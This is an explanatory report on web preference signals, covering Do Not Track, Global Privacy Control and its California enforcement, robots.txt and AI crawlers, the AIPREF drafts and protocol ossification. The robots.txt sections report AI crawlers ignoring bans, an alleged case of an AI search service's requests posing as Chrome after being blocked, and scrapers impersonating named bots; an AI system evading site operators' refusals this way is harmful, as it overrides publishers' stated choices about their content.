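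Advertisers objected to defaults partly because of how many users would send the signal. In July 2013 Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, another trade group, told the working group that his members saw the signal from 20–25% of users and expected it to approach 50%. He said the industry had once been ready to treat DNT as an opt-out from targeted advertising, but that this was "no longer tenable". The DAA's own opt-out cost advertisers very little because so few people used it: fewer than 2 million Americans, or less than 1% of the population, had done so by April 2013.

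Some of these signals came from antivirus programs, browser add-ons and network equipment rather than from users. Wiley predicted that the share could pass 80%. Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked for published evidence, and the co-chairs concluded that the group had no agreed facts. In November 2018 the search company DuckDuckGo found that about 23% of US adults had turned DNT on, as Hoyt reports, which is lower than those forecasts. Microsoft had stopped turning DNT on by default in April 2015, more than three years earlier, so the 23% figure is harder to dismiss as the result of one browser maker's decision.

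There is no comparable count of the companies that honoured the signal. Hoyt writes that the vast majority of websites ignored it and names only a few that honoured it, including Twitter, Reddit, Medium and Pinterest. Yahoo withdrew its support in 2014, and Twitter in May 2017. Reddit also stopped, and by July 2020 only Medium and Pinterest were left on Hoyt's list.

In March 2019, Safari became the first major browser to drop DNT. Apple removed the setting because the header could help companies track people. Trackers can recognise a browser by its combination of settings. If about a quarter of users send DNT, a tracker that sees it can rule out the other three-quarters, which makes the browser slightly easier to identify.

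### Why websites did not honour the signal

Companies that gave up on DNT usually blamed the lack of an agreed meaning. Reddit wrote that there was no accepted standard for responding to the signal, and Twitter gave a similar reason. Their complaint was reasonable. Narayanan, quoted in Stanford CIS's *'Do not track'?*, described the problem as "opt out of what?", and a company that guessed wrong could disappoint its users while believing it had complied.

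However, the confusion did not prevent anyone from acting. Twitter honoured DNT for years without an agreed definition, and treated it as a request not to collect data, which was the stricter reading. The DAA could have applied its own narrower reading, as it had promised at the White House. The working group eventually published a definition of tracking and a set of rules, which *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) describes as practices "to which a server may claim adherence". Few companies claimed it. The advertisers had left by then and had never accepted those rules, so this is not a perfect test, but it suggests that many companies disliked what DNT would cost them more than they disliked its vagueness.

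Narayanan's explanation, quoted in Stanford CIS's *How the tragic death of Do Not Track ruined the web*, is that the prospect of a federal law led advertisers to negotiate. When no law came, the long negotiations helped them by creating "the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process" that seemed to make regulation unnecessary. If the talks failed, advertisers could go on tracking nearly everyone. ClickZ's article on the failure of DNT similarly argued, from the industry's side, that privacy activists had not thought hard enough about how advertisers would fare without a deal.

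This was much less obvious at the time. AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates in W3C Group Reach for Do Not Track Cyanide Pill* reported a general view that failed talks would make blunt legislation more likely, which would hurt the industry. Mayer thought browser makers had already shifted the balance because they could simply block trackers. "The leverage is now on the consumer's side," he said in AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With Do Not Track*. Mozilla was planning to block third-party cookies by default.

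Congress never passed the law that advertisers were supposed to fear. Senators introduced Do Not Track bills in 2013 and 2019, but neither had become law when Hoyt wrote in 2020. Mayer was right about the browsers, but their protections arrived after the working group had closed. Firefox added default protection against third-party tracking cookies in September 2019, and Microsoft's Edge added tracking prevention in January 2020. Advertisers therefore lost little by walking away while the talks lasted. This fits Narayanan's account of their incentives, but it does not prove that they dragged out the talks on purpose. The DAA spent two years and considerable money on the talks, and Swire, who had good reason to be annoyed with it, said the problem was hard and did not call the industry insincere.

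The industry's complaint about procedure explains the bitterness of 2013 better than what followed. Once the DAA had left, its members were free to honour the DNT header without the W3C. The industry's complaint about competition was more substantial. The draft rules mainly restricted third parties and let a website go on collecting data about its own visitors. Alan Chapell, who advised advertising companies, warned that this would favour large companies such as Google, Apple and Yahoo, which deal directly with huge numbers of users, over smaller firms that depend on other companies' websites. If those smaller firms honoured DNT, they could lose data and also lose business to larger rivals.

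The last explanation is that no law required websites to honour DNT. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, points out that a website that ignored it faced no punishment and no regulator. A company that publicly promised to honour DNT took on slightly more legal risk, because US regulators can act against deceptive promises, so the safest course was to promise nothing. The law firm Perkins Coie advised companies to make sure their handling of DNT matched what they told users.

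But a privacy law would have helped DNT only if it had required companies to treat the signal as a binding choice. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has required a legal basis, such as consent, for handling personal data, with heavy fines for violations. W3C extended the working group's charter so that it could discuss using DNT to manage that consent, but the effort still failed within a year. Websites could ask for consent with pop-up banners they worded themselves, and nothing in the regulation obliged them to read a browser's header instead.

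The bargaining and legal explanations are therefore connected. Advertisers had little reason to reach an agreement because no law penalised them for ignoring the signal, and the arguments over definitions and defaults gave them a respectable reason to refuse. Hoyt describes one attempt to put pressure on them without a law. Privacy Badger, a browser add-on, sent DNT and blocked suspected trackers, but unblocked any company that published a promise to honour the signal. Few advertisers made the promise, perhaps because too few people used the add-on for its blocking to hurt them. Global Privacy Control, a later signal, makes a similar request that has legal force.

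## Global Privacy Control: a similar request backed by law

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser signal that users can send to ask a website not to sell their personal information or share it with other companies for advertising. Researchers, privacy groups, browser makers and two newspapers brought the idea to W3C in April 2020, fifteen months after the Do Not Track group closed. Unlike a Do Not Track request, a GPC request matched a right that Californians already had.

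### A header that takes its meaning from the law

A browser with GPC enabled adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request and gives scripts on the page a matching value. The design is a simpler version of DNT, without the second value or the reply field. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), a draft of the specification, requires websites to treat "Sec-GPC: 0" as if the field were absent, so users can opt out or express no preference but cannot use the header to consent. The draft also rules out extensions, because developers tend to test for an exact value and any addition would break the test. Under the same draft, intermediaries MUST NOT remove the header.

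A website can publish a small file, gpc.json, to state that it supports the signal. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) counted 18 such files in its sample in November 2022 and 56 a year later. By August 2026 more than 385,000 websites had one, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), the record of a design review. A website can publish the file without changing anything else.

The specification does not oblige anyone to stop selling data. Where no law applies, it allows websites to interpret the signal as they see fit, much as they could with DNT.

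The obligation comes from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, which gave residents the right to tell a business to stop selling their personal information and let them appoint someone else to make the request. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Legal and Implementation Considerations Guide* explains that GPC's designers built the signal to match such rights. In January 2021 California's attorney general told businesses that a GPC signal was a binding opt-out. By then voters had approved an amendment that spelled out the legal force of such signals and created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy).

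*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the law's definitions of "sell" and "share". A company "sells" data if it transfers the data for money or anything else of value, and "shares" data if it transfers the data for advertising based on behaviour across different websites, whether or not anyone pays. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) requires a business that sells or shares data to treat the signal as a valid opt-out for the browser or device that sent it.

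Suppose a Californian with GPC switched on opens a newspaper article that carries an ad from an advertising network. Under the CCPA, the newspaper must stop selling the reader's data to the network or sharing it with the network. The newspaper can still send data to a service provider, a company whose contract forbids it from using the data for its own purposes. The newspaper can also still choose ads based on what the reader does on the newspaper's own website. Gahnberg (2024) notes in *AI-Control* that this approach moved responsibility to the website that the user chose to visit.

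The CCPA covers only companies that have at least $25 million in yearly revenue, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn half their revenue from selling such data.

### Which states and browsers are involved

PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, reports that several compliance trackers counted twelve states with a duty to honour such signals at the start of 2026: Oregon, California, Montana, Colorado, Texas, Nebraska, Minnesota, Maryland, Delaware, New Jersey, Connecticut and New Hampshire. Other trackers count eleven or eight because they treat laws awaiting further rules differently. In August 2026, GPC's editors counted only "at least five" states that require GPC itself: California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon. This count is probably lower because many of the laws require companies to honour a universal signal without naming one. GPC is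 the only signal on Colorado's official list of binding signals. Texas and Nebraska accept signals that another state recognises.

Some state laws also settle whether a browser may send the signal by default, the question that divided Microsoft and the advertisers over Internet Explorer 10. Colorado allows this for products marketed as privacy tools but not for general-purpose, pre-installed browsers. Brave and DuckDuckGo have the signal on by default, and Firefox offers it as a setting, according to Global Privacy Control's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Chrome, Safari and Edge, which most people use, had no built-in GPC setting when PPC Land surveyed them in 2026. In January 2026, Czarnecki's *Intent to Prototype* proposed adding one to Chromium, the open-source code underneath Chrome.

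California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, will require browser makers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out setting from 1 January 2027. Users will still have to switch it on. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) also proposed rules that would name GPC and require businesses to honour an opt-out signal before they load trackers that sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

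### The penalties so far

California has brought most of the known cases. The details below come from W3C's legal guide, PPC Land, Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*, De La Torre's *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (2026), and CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

| Date | Company | Penalty | Allegation or finding |
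|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Defined "sale" too narrowly and did not treat GPC as an opt-out |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Investigators still found 118 advertising cookies after opting out by banner, link and GPC |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | Violations of the CCPA |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Failures in handling opt-outs |
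| Early 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1.1 million | Failures in its opt-out mechanism |
| November 2026 | FedEx | $2.975 million | Shared visitors' data with advertisers without telling them or letting them opt out |
| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals, and its "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracking pixel |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million | Did not process opt-out signals, did not explain how it handled them and made opting out harder than necessary |
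| November 2026 | Filson | $217,987 | Systemic failures to comply |

Some of these cases, such as FedEx's, may have had little to do with GPC. California also obtained $12.75 million from General Motors in 2026, but that case concerned data from connected vehicles.

The penalties in the table add up to about $13.6 million over four years, which is little for companies of this size. But the orders that came with them can be more demanding. Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices, review each new tracker before adding it, and include opt-outs made by signal in its published request figures. Filson has to stop selling or sharing data tied to visitors' devices until it can certify that it complies. Filson's fine was low because the company showed that it could not pay a multi-million-dollar one.

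Enforcement has also spread beyond California. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation with CalPrivacy into companies that ignored GPC. The Polaris investigation led to Minnesota's first action under its privacy law.

Since January 2026, California has also required a business to show visitors whether it has processed their signal. DNT left this kind of reply up to each website. Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many consent banners show this information "in the most confusing way possible" and wonders whether some companies intend the confusion.

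### How many websites comply

An early study found that 12% of sites complied in August 2022, more than a year and a half after the attorney general had called the signal binding. Hausladen and colleagues, who cite that figure, later ran a larger study of 11,708 websites with enough traffic that the CCPA probably applied. They looked for trackers belonging to companies that buy or collect personal data. Their crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, sent GPC and read each site's "privacy strings", short codes that show advertising partners whether a visitor has opted out. A site passed only if every string it used recorded the opt-out.

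Among sites that used any of the strings, 44% complied by this test in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. These sites made up only about a third of those that appeared to sell or share data, so only about 15% of that larger group visibly recorded the user's choice. Some of the others may have stopped the transfers in a way the crawler could not detect.

*One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) is the most recent academic measurement. Between August and November 2025, Aziz and Wilson crawled 7,896 popular websites from internet addresses in California, first without opting out and then with several kinds of opt-out. With GPC on, 46.6% of sites using the advertising industry's older string set it to "opted out", as did 47.2% of sites using its replacement. Hausladen and colleagues had found only 15% for the newer string in April 2024, so websites had become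 much better at using it.

Aziz and Wilson also checked whether advertisers received the user's choice, and most did not. Even on websites that supported the strings, 82.7% of the advertisers contacted in the first crawl never received one. Opting out, by whichever method, led 54–60% of websites to load less material from advertisers, but almost none removed it all. Between 29% and 38% of websites loaded at least as many tracking pixels as before, which are invisible images that report a visit to another company. Opting out through a website's own consent tool had more effect than relying on GPC.

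A March 2026 audit by webXray tested 7,634 popular sites from a California home connection and found that 55% set advertising cookies despite GPC. webXray sells its software to lawyers who sue over privacy violations, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out, so it has an interest in finding violations. The 55% figure is also only a rough guide to how many sites broke the law, because the CCPA does not forbid cookies. GPC does seem to reduce tracking cookies, and *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) found about 30% fewer persistent ones on average with GPC on.

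Compliance therefore rose a good deal between 2022 and late 2023, but the measurements show little further progress by late 2025. The samples and tests differ too much to give an exact trend. All of them predate the November 2026 penalties, so the effect of the penalties is still unknown.

### What a crawler can and cannot see

When a crawler with GPC switched on visits an online shop, the page may send the crawler's cookie identifier to an advertising company. The crawler can record the transfer, the cookie and any string sent with it, but it cannot read the contract between the two companies. If that contract makes the advertising company a service provider, the transfer may be legal. Aziz and Wilson reduced but could not eliminate this problem by studying only companies that websites publicly list as authorised to sell their advertising space.

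A crawler can also miss violations. The shop could collect details of a purchase itself and later send them to Meta from its own server, without going through a browser. PPC Land notes that Meta cannot tell from such a transfer that the shopper had sent GPC.

A crawler also cannot detect what a recipient does with the data. Google promises in its documentation that its advertising products will respond to GPC in certain states by showing only non-personalised advertisements. webXray reported that Google failed its test 86% of the time, but a test that counts cookies would fail Google even if it kept that promise. Checking whether Google keeps it requires access to Google's systems. Earlier research cited by Hausladen and colleagues found that regulators had no way to audit whether advertising networks stop using data after an opt-out.

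### Where the signal has no legal force

Some states' privacy laws do not mention universal signals, and GPC probably has no effect there, according to W3C's guide. Most states and the federal government have no comprehensive privacy law. GPC is not a request to delete data, and mobile apps have no equivalent signal.

GPC's status is unsettled in the European Union. EU law generally requires consent before a website stores a tracking cookie, whether or not anyone later sells the data, so an opt-out from sale does not fit EU law well. The European Commission proposed making machine-readable privacy signals enforceable, but in June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the proposal from its position. The European Parliament could still restore it. W3C's reviewers were satisfied with GPC overall but worried that its close ties to US law, combined with the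 ban on extensions, might limit its use elsewhere.

### How much the law explains

Besides having legal force, GPC is a clearer and narrower request than DNT and comes with rules about defaults. It is also easier to test, because a tester can watch for data transfers when a page loads and compare them with a legal definition.

The best evidence that law matters is that Google treats the same header differently in different states. PPC Land reports that Google extended its GPC response to Delaware and Oregon in November 2025, about six weeks before their requirements took effect. The header, its meaning and the browsers' defaults had not changed. Google is only one company, and some others may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, but Google's timing is hard to explain without the law.

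A clearer definition would probably not have been enough, since few companies adopted the one W3C eventually published for DNT. GPC's clarity also comes largely from the statute. California's legislature defined "sale", so W3C did not have to argue with advertisers again over the definition, and when Sephora interpreted the term narrowly, the attorney general could penalise it.

GPC's narrower scope probably helped too. Companies can still use what they learn on their own websites, so GPC restricts large platforms less than a ban on tracking would. Amazon received about 349.5 million advertising opt-outs in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC already on, but it can still use customers' behaviour on its own site. No study has separated this effect from that of the law.

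The law alone was also not enough to bring about widespread compliance, which stood at 12% in August 2022. California fined Sephora that month, and by the end of 2023 the measured rate was several times higher. New regulations arrived in the same period, so the fine cannot be credited with the whole increase.

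## robots.txt and AI crawlers

Unlike Global Privacy Control, which sends a visitor's request to a website, a robots.txt file gives automated visitors a request from the website's operator. It lists the pages they should leave alone, and compliance is voluntary.

Martijn Koster devised the Robots Exclusion Protocol in 1994, after crawlers overwhelmed his website. It remained an informal convention until September 2022, when the IETF published it as RFC 9309. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) mostly documented what large search engines were already doing. Three of its four authors worked at Google.

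### How a crawler reads the file

Suppose a newspaper publishes this file at the address /robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ModelBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: SearchBot
Disallow: /archive/
```

A crawler looks for the group of rules with its own name and follows only that group. If no group has its name, it follows the one marked with an asterisk. Within a group, the crawler applies the rule with the longest path that matches the page's address.

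| Crawler | Page it wants | May it fetch the page? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelBot | /news/flood.html | No | Only "/" matches, and that rule disallows everything |
| ModelBot | /press/launch.html | Yes | "/press/" is a longer match than "/" |
| SearchBot | /drafts/budget.html | Yes | SearchBot has its own group, so the general ban on drafts does not apply to it |
| NewBot | /news/flood.html | Yes | No group names NewBot, and the general group bans only drafts |

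The newspaper probably did not mean to let SearchBot read its drafts, and would have to repeat the ban on drafts in SearchBot's group. NewBot is a bigger problem, because a new AI company's crawler can take nearly everything until the newspaper learns the crawler's name.

If a site's robots.txt file is missing, the crawler MAY fetch anything. If the server is broken, the crawler MUST assume that the whole site is off limits. After a long outage, such as 30 days, the crawler MAY treat the file as missing.

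"Robots Exclusion Protocol" (RFC 9309) requires a crawler that successfully downloads a site's robots.txt file to follow the rules it can parse. But it also describes these as rules "that crawlers are requested to honor" and says they "are not a form of access authorization". The file doesn't stop a server from sending a disallowed page to a crawler that asks for it. It also makes the paths it lists public, so the standard advises operators who want real protection to use something like a password.

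### Why search engines complied, and what AI changed

Search engines had no general legal duty to obey robots.txt, but they lost little by doing so. Site owners wanted visitors from search results and search engines wanted pages worth listing, so both benefited from cooperating. The rules also helped search engines by steering crawlers away from useless pages, such as endless calendars. Site owners could easily identify who ran a large crawler, and could block it if it misbehaved.

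Operators who crawled for purposes other than search had less reason to comply. In 2017 the Internet Archive, which preserves old copies of web pages, said it was moving away from following robots.txt because website operators had written the files for search engines.

AI companies have more to lose by complying. A company that trains a model on a newspaper's articles gets something valuable without having to send readers back. An AI assistant that fetches and summarises an article may give the reader no reason to visit the newspaper's site. A company that obeys a ban gives up the text, and the newspaper has little to offer in exchange unless the two sign a licence.

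The protocol also has no rules for how a page may be used after it has been fetched. Gary Illyes of Google, one of its authors, said in an October 2026 video that the standard covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*). A publisher cannot use an ordinary rule to accept a crawler for search and refuse it for training.

Google worked around this with Google-Extended, a name that a website can put in robots.txt to refuse the use of its crawled pages for training Gemini models and for "grounding", which means giving a model current pages to base an answer on. The website stays in Google Search. But according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), the name does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI answers inside Google Search. *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that Google's help page listed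 a separate "Search generative AI control" in October 2026.

Many publishers responded to AI by banning AI crawlers in robots.txt. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, most often against OpenAI's crawlers, and more slowly after the first surge. A small but growing number of sites invite AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If AI companies obey these bans, their training data may therefore contain a larger share of misinformation.

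### How often AI crawlers comply

There is no reliable overall rate of compliance with robots.txt. The most informative experiment is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), which followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The researchers put progressively stricter robots.txt files on their own institution's websites and checked the server logs. When a file banned everything, an obedient bot would request only robots.txt and score 1, while a bot that requested it once and then three pages would score 0.25.

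Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, from a request to slow down to a complete ban. Crawlers used for search engine optimisation complied most, followed closely by AI assistants, which fetch pages for users, and AI search crawlers. The researchers had not expected AI bots to comply so well. But AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt, so some may have satisfied the milder rules without reading them. Compliance varied widely between individual bots, and bots may behave differently on a large newspaper's websites than on the one institution's websites studied.

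TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt on its customers' sites rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about scraping. The share could also rise because more publishers added bans, even if the bots' behaviour didn't change.

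More recent data measure how often AI crawlers request robots.txt, which is a poor guide to whether they comply with it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports data from the company ScalePost on more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 a day for each property. The standard lets a crawler reuse its copy of the file for 24 hours, so a compliant crawler could fetch 10,000 pages for each request for robots.txt.

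All of these measurements depend on bots identifying themselves accurately. A scraper that uses the name of OpenAI's crawler can make OpenAI's compliance look worse than it is, and one that identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser may not appear in the figures. Earlier work cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed part of the shortfall to such impersonation. Another study cited there found that major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt. The large companies' named crawlers therefore probably comply more often than the headlines suggest, but nobody has a good estimate of how much scraping happens under false names.

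### When a user asks for the page

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading robots.txt. Cloudflare had registered new domains and banned all bots from them, but Perplexity's assistant still gave details from the pages when asked about them. Cloudflare also reported that after it blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from software posing as Chrome. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic, and that fetching a page for a user is not crawling. Cloudflare had an interest in the dispute because it sells tools for controlling bots.

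Google and OpenAI shared Perplexity's view that robots.txt need not apply to user requests. Google wrote in its documentation that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. In December 2025, OpenAI changed its documentation to state that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, the agent that opens pages during a conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, let websites use robots.txt to block its equivalent, Claude-User. Because of OpenAI's change, measurements from early 2025 may overstate how often AI assistants now comply.

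A browser does not check robots.txt before it opens a page, because a person has asked for that page. Operators argue that if the person asks an assistant to open it instead, the request is still the person's, and that a website should not get to choose which software its readers use. A single fetch also causes none of the overload that led Koster to write the protocol.

Publishers reply that the user usually never sees the page. The assistant reads it and returns a summary that omits the advertisements and the invitation to subscribe, and that can replace the visit. One question can also lead the assistant to fetch pages from many websites the user never named. Across millions of users, this takes as much from publishers as crawling does.

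RFC 9309 does not settle whether an AI assistant that reads web pages for a user counts as a crawler. It defines crawlers as "automated clients" and gives the example of search engines that follow links from page to page. An assistant is automated, but it may open only one page. The comparison with a browser is convincing when a user pastes in a link and asks for a translation, but much less so when the user asks a general question and the assistant chooses what to read, as a search engine does.

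### What AIPREF would let a website express

Around the start of 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, to give websites a standard way to state how others may use their content. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories in the September 2026 draft:

| Category | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | train-ai | Using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model |
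| AI use | ai-use | Giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user directly provided it |
| Search | search | Selecting content and directing users to where it came from, with a link and without AI summaries |

A website can allow or disallow each category or leave it unstated. For example, "train-ai=n, search=y" disallows AI training, allows search and leaves AI use unstated. If two statements about the same content conflict, disallowing takes precedence. A companion IETF draft would put these statements in robots.txt or in a Content-Usage header that the server sends with the page.

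The participants have nearly agreed on training. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that they argued longer and more heatedly over search but have mostly settled on a provisional definition. They still disagree about AI use, where the dispute over user requests has become a question about the word "directly". A user who uploads a document has directly provided it, but the group has not decided whether a user who pastes a link has directly provided the linked content.

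The group has also disagreed about when a recipient may disregard a refusal. An August version of IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2025) listed examples such as an archive preserving web pages or an organisation making captions for disabled people. The current draft leaves out all such questions. Keller and Thomson write that anyone who receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it, and they take no position on what the absence of a preference should mean. IETF's *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (2026), a separate proposal on exceptions, notes that the consequences of ignoring a preference could vary with each country's law.

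AIPREF is behind schedule. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for both drafts, and in July it listed the companion draft as expired. The September vocabulary draft still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. On 25 November the chairs told participants to stop making sustained antitrust arguments, writing that the group could not judge legal claims and that such debates were holding up technical work (Nottingham, 2026, *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*). Ending these arguments may help the group finish a vocabulary, but the group cannot fix many publishers' main difficulty, which is that they depend too heavily on a dominant search engine to leave it.

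### Four companies adopt a shortcut

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a simpler signal, and an Anthropic engineer told the AIPREF mailing list that his company was already building support for it. That engineer, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a single name that stands for AI training by any company. A website that wants to refuse training everywhere except on its press pages would write:

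```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name follows RFC 9309's rules for crawler names, so existing software can read these lines. A publisher would no longer need to list every AI company's crawler, which would solve the NewBot problem for companies that take part.

But the companies do not all interpret the signal the same way. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes a voluntary commitment about "foundational generative AI training". *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) explains that at Google the same lines will also keep a website out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages. Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI promised only "the coming months", and Anthropic gave no date.

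Kelley's proposal has no formal standing in the IETF, though Cooper thinks adoption by four such large companies could make it the standard in practice. Cooper also points out that the proposal lacks an equally simple way to allow search but refuse training, which Google and Microsoft could have backed, since they account for almost the whole web search market.

Publishers' representatives were harsher. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objected that companies had backed the draft before the IETF reviewed it, and that the draft treats training as permitted unless a website refuses. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company for publishers, called it "window dressing", according to Abu-Fadel. He pointed out that the companies had not promised to stop buying text from other scrapers or using public collections such as Common Crawl. Meta has not committed to the signal.

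### Law and locks

European law gives a refusal more weight. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved its rights, which for online content can be done with a machine-readable notice. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. Cooper counts most of the largest American and European model companies among them, although Meta declined to sign when the code came out. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could not fine model providers before August 2026, so this legal backing is much newer than that of California's privacy opt-out.

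In December 2025 a US federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis, which owns the technology site CNET, that OpenAI broke the law against circumventing technical protections by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. He reasoned that a robots.txt file does not control access to a page any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. This is consistent with the statement in the robots.txt standard that its rules are not access control. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not decide whether copying the articles infringed copyright.

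Publishers can also enforce a block through a content delivery network, a company whose servers stand between a website and its visitors and can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. In July 2025 Cloudflare, one of the largest of these companies, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' websites. The block works only if Cloudflare recognises the crawler. A scraper that convincingly imitates a person's browser can still get through, and stricter filters risk shutting out real readers and archives.

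A site also cannot block a crawler for one use of its pages and allow it for another. Cloudflare therefore also offers a signal, a line in robots.txt that states separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. A newspaper that blocks Google's search crawler will eventually lose its place in Google's results, so if it wants to appear there without being used for AI, it still has to rely on Google to honour its request.

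## Protocol ossification: features that network equipment blocks or loses

Websites that ignored Do Not Track did receive the request, but other signals can be lost in transit. On many networks, messages cross equipment that belongs to other companies, and some of that equipment blocks or discards anything unfamiliar. Over time, this can make part of a protocol unusable even though the specification still allows it, a problem engineers call ossification.

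### How unused features stop working

Suppose a protocol has a field that can hold any number from 0 to 255, and for ten years every product sends 0. A firewall maker tests its product against current traffic and adds a rule that drops messages with any other number. No customer complains, because no such messages exist. Then a standards body gives the number 1 a meaning, and a new version of a browser starts sending it. Pages stop loading in that version for everyone behind the firewall. The old version still works, so users blame the new one, and the browser maker removes the feature.

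Thomson and Pauly write in RFC 9170, the internet engineers' main account of the problem, that unused mechanisms fail most often. Even rare failures can make developers give up on a feature, because the failures make their product less reliable than its rivals. Repairs are slow because somebody has to identify the fault, find the company responsible, arrange a corrected release, contact the operators who run the old version and wait for them to install the new one. A rarely used feature of an agent protocol could face the same problem.

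An appendix to their text, which the IETF hosts, gives examples from across the internet:

- **Domain names.** The domain name system, which translates names into addresses, stores different kinds of information in different record types. Old software handled new types so badly that introducing one took years. The designers of SPF, a check against forged email, put their data in the general-purpose text record instead.
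- **Internet addresses.** The original internet protocol set aside a block of addresses for the future without saying what they were for. Engineers later reclaimed part of it, but nobody has managed to use the rest, about 268 million addresses.
- **Faster connections.** TCP Fast Open was an extension that let computers send data sooner when they opened a connection. Very few network routes failed to handle it, but those few were enough to prevent its deployment.

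Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes at once, was easier to deploy. If equipment blocks the extension, the connection continues without it, so developers can deploy it wherever it works. Systems also keep working without most optional oversight controls, so users may never notice when equipment removes them.

Heavy use keeps a feature working. Email software needs header fields to deliver messages and regularly encounters new ones, so people would soon notice a program that mishandled unknown fields. Engineers can sometimes rescue a feature that has started to ossify. Some domain name servers could not handle an extension mechanism called EDNS, so for years other software switched it off when contacting them. In 2019 the industry removed this workaround on an agreed "flag day". The change took extensive coordination and cut most users off from the few servers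 that nobody had fixed.

### How TLS 1.3 got past old equipment

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Software using version 1.3, published in 2018, could not openly declare that version number.

Under earlier versions of TLS, a browser opened a connection by sending the highest version it supported, and the server replied with the highest version both supported. A browser that offered 1.3 to an older server should have received 1.2 in reply and used that. The rule was well designed, but some servers and intermediaries implemented it wrongly and broke off the connection when they received an unknown version number. Nobody noticed the fault while 1.2 was the highest version in use.

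The IETF appendix reports failures in "a non-trivial proportion of sessions" but gives no percentage. Users would have noticed even a low failure rate. If 1% of connections failed, someone whose browser contacted 300 servers in a day would find three that did not respond, and all three would work in a competitor's browser.

Browser makers had dealt with earlier faults of this kind by trying again with an older version. But an attacker who could interrupt a connection could then push the browser down to an old version with known weaknesses. The designers of TLS 1.3 chose a disguise instead:

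1. The browser puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field, where faulty equipment expects it.
2. It lists the versions it really supports, including 1.3, in a separate extension.
3. A server that knows TLS 1.3 reads the extension and chooses from the list. An older server ignores the extension and answers with 1.2.
4. If they agree on 1.3, the rest of the opening exchange imitates a resumed TLS 1.2 session, because some intermediaries also inspected the server's reply.

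The old version field still exists, but it no longer does its job.

### GREASE: meaningless values that keep a feature usable

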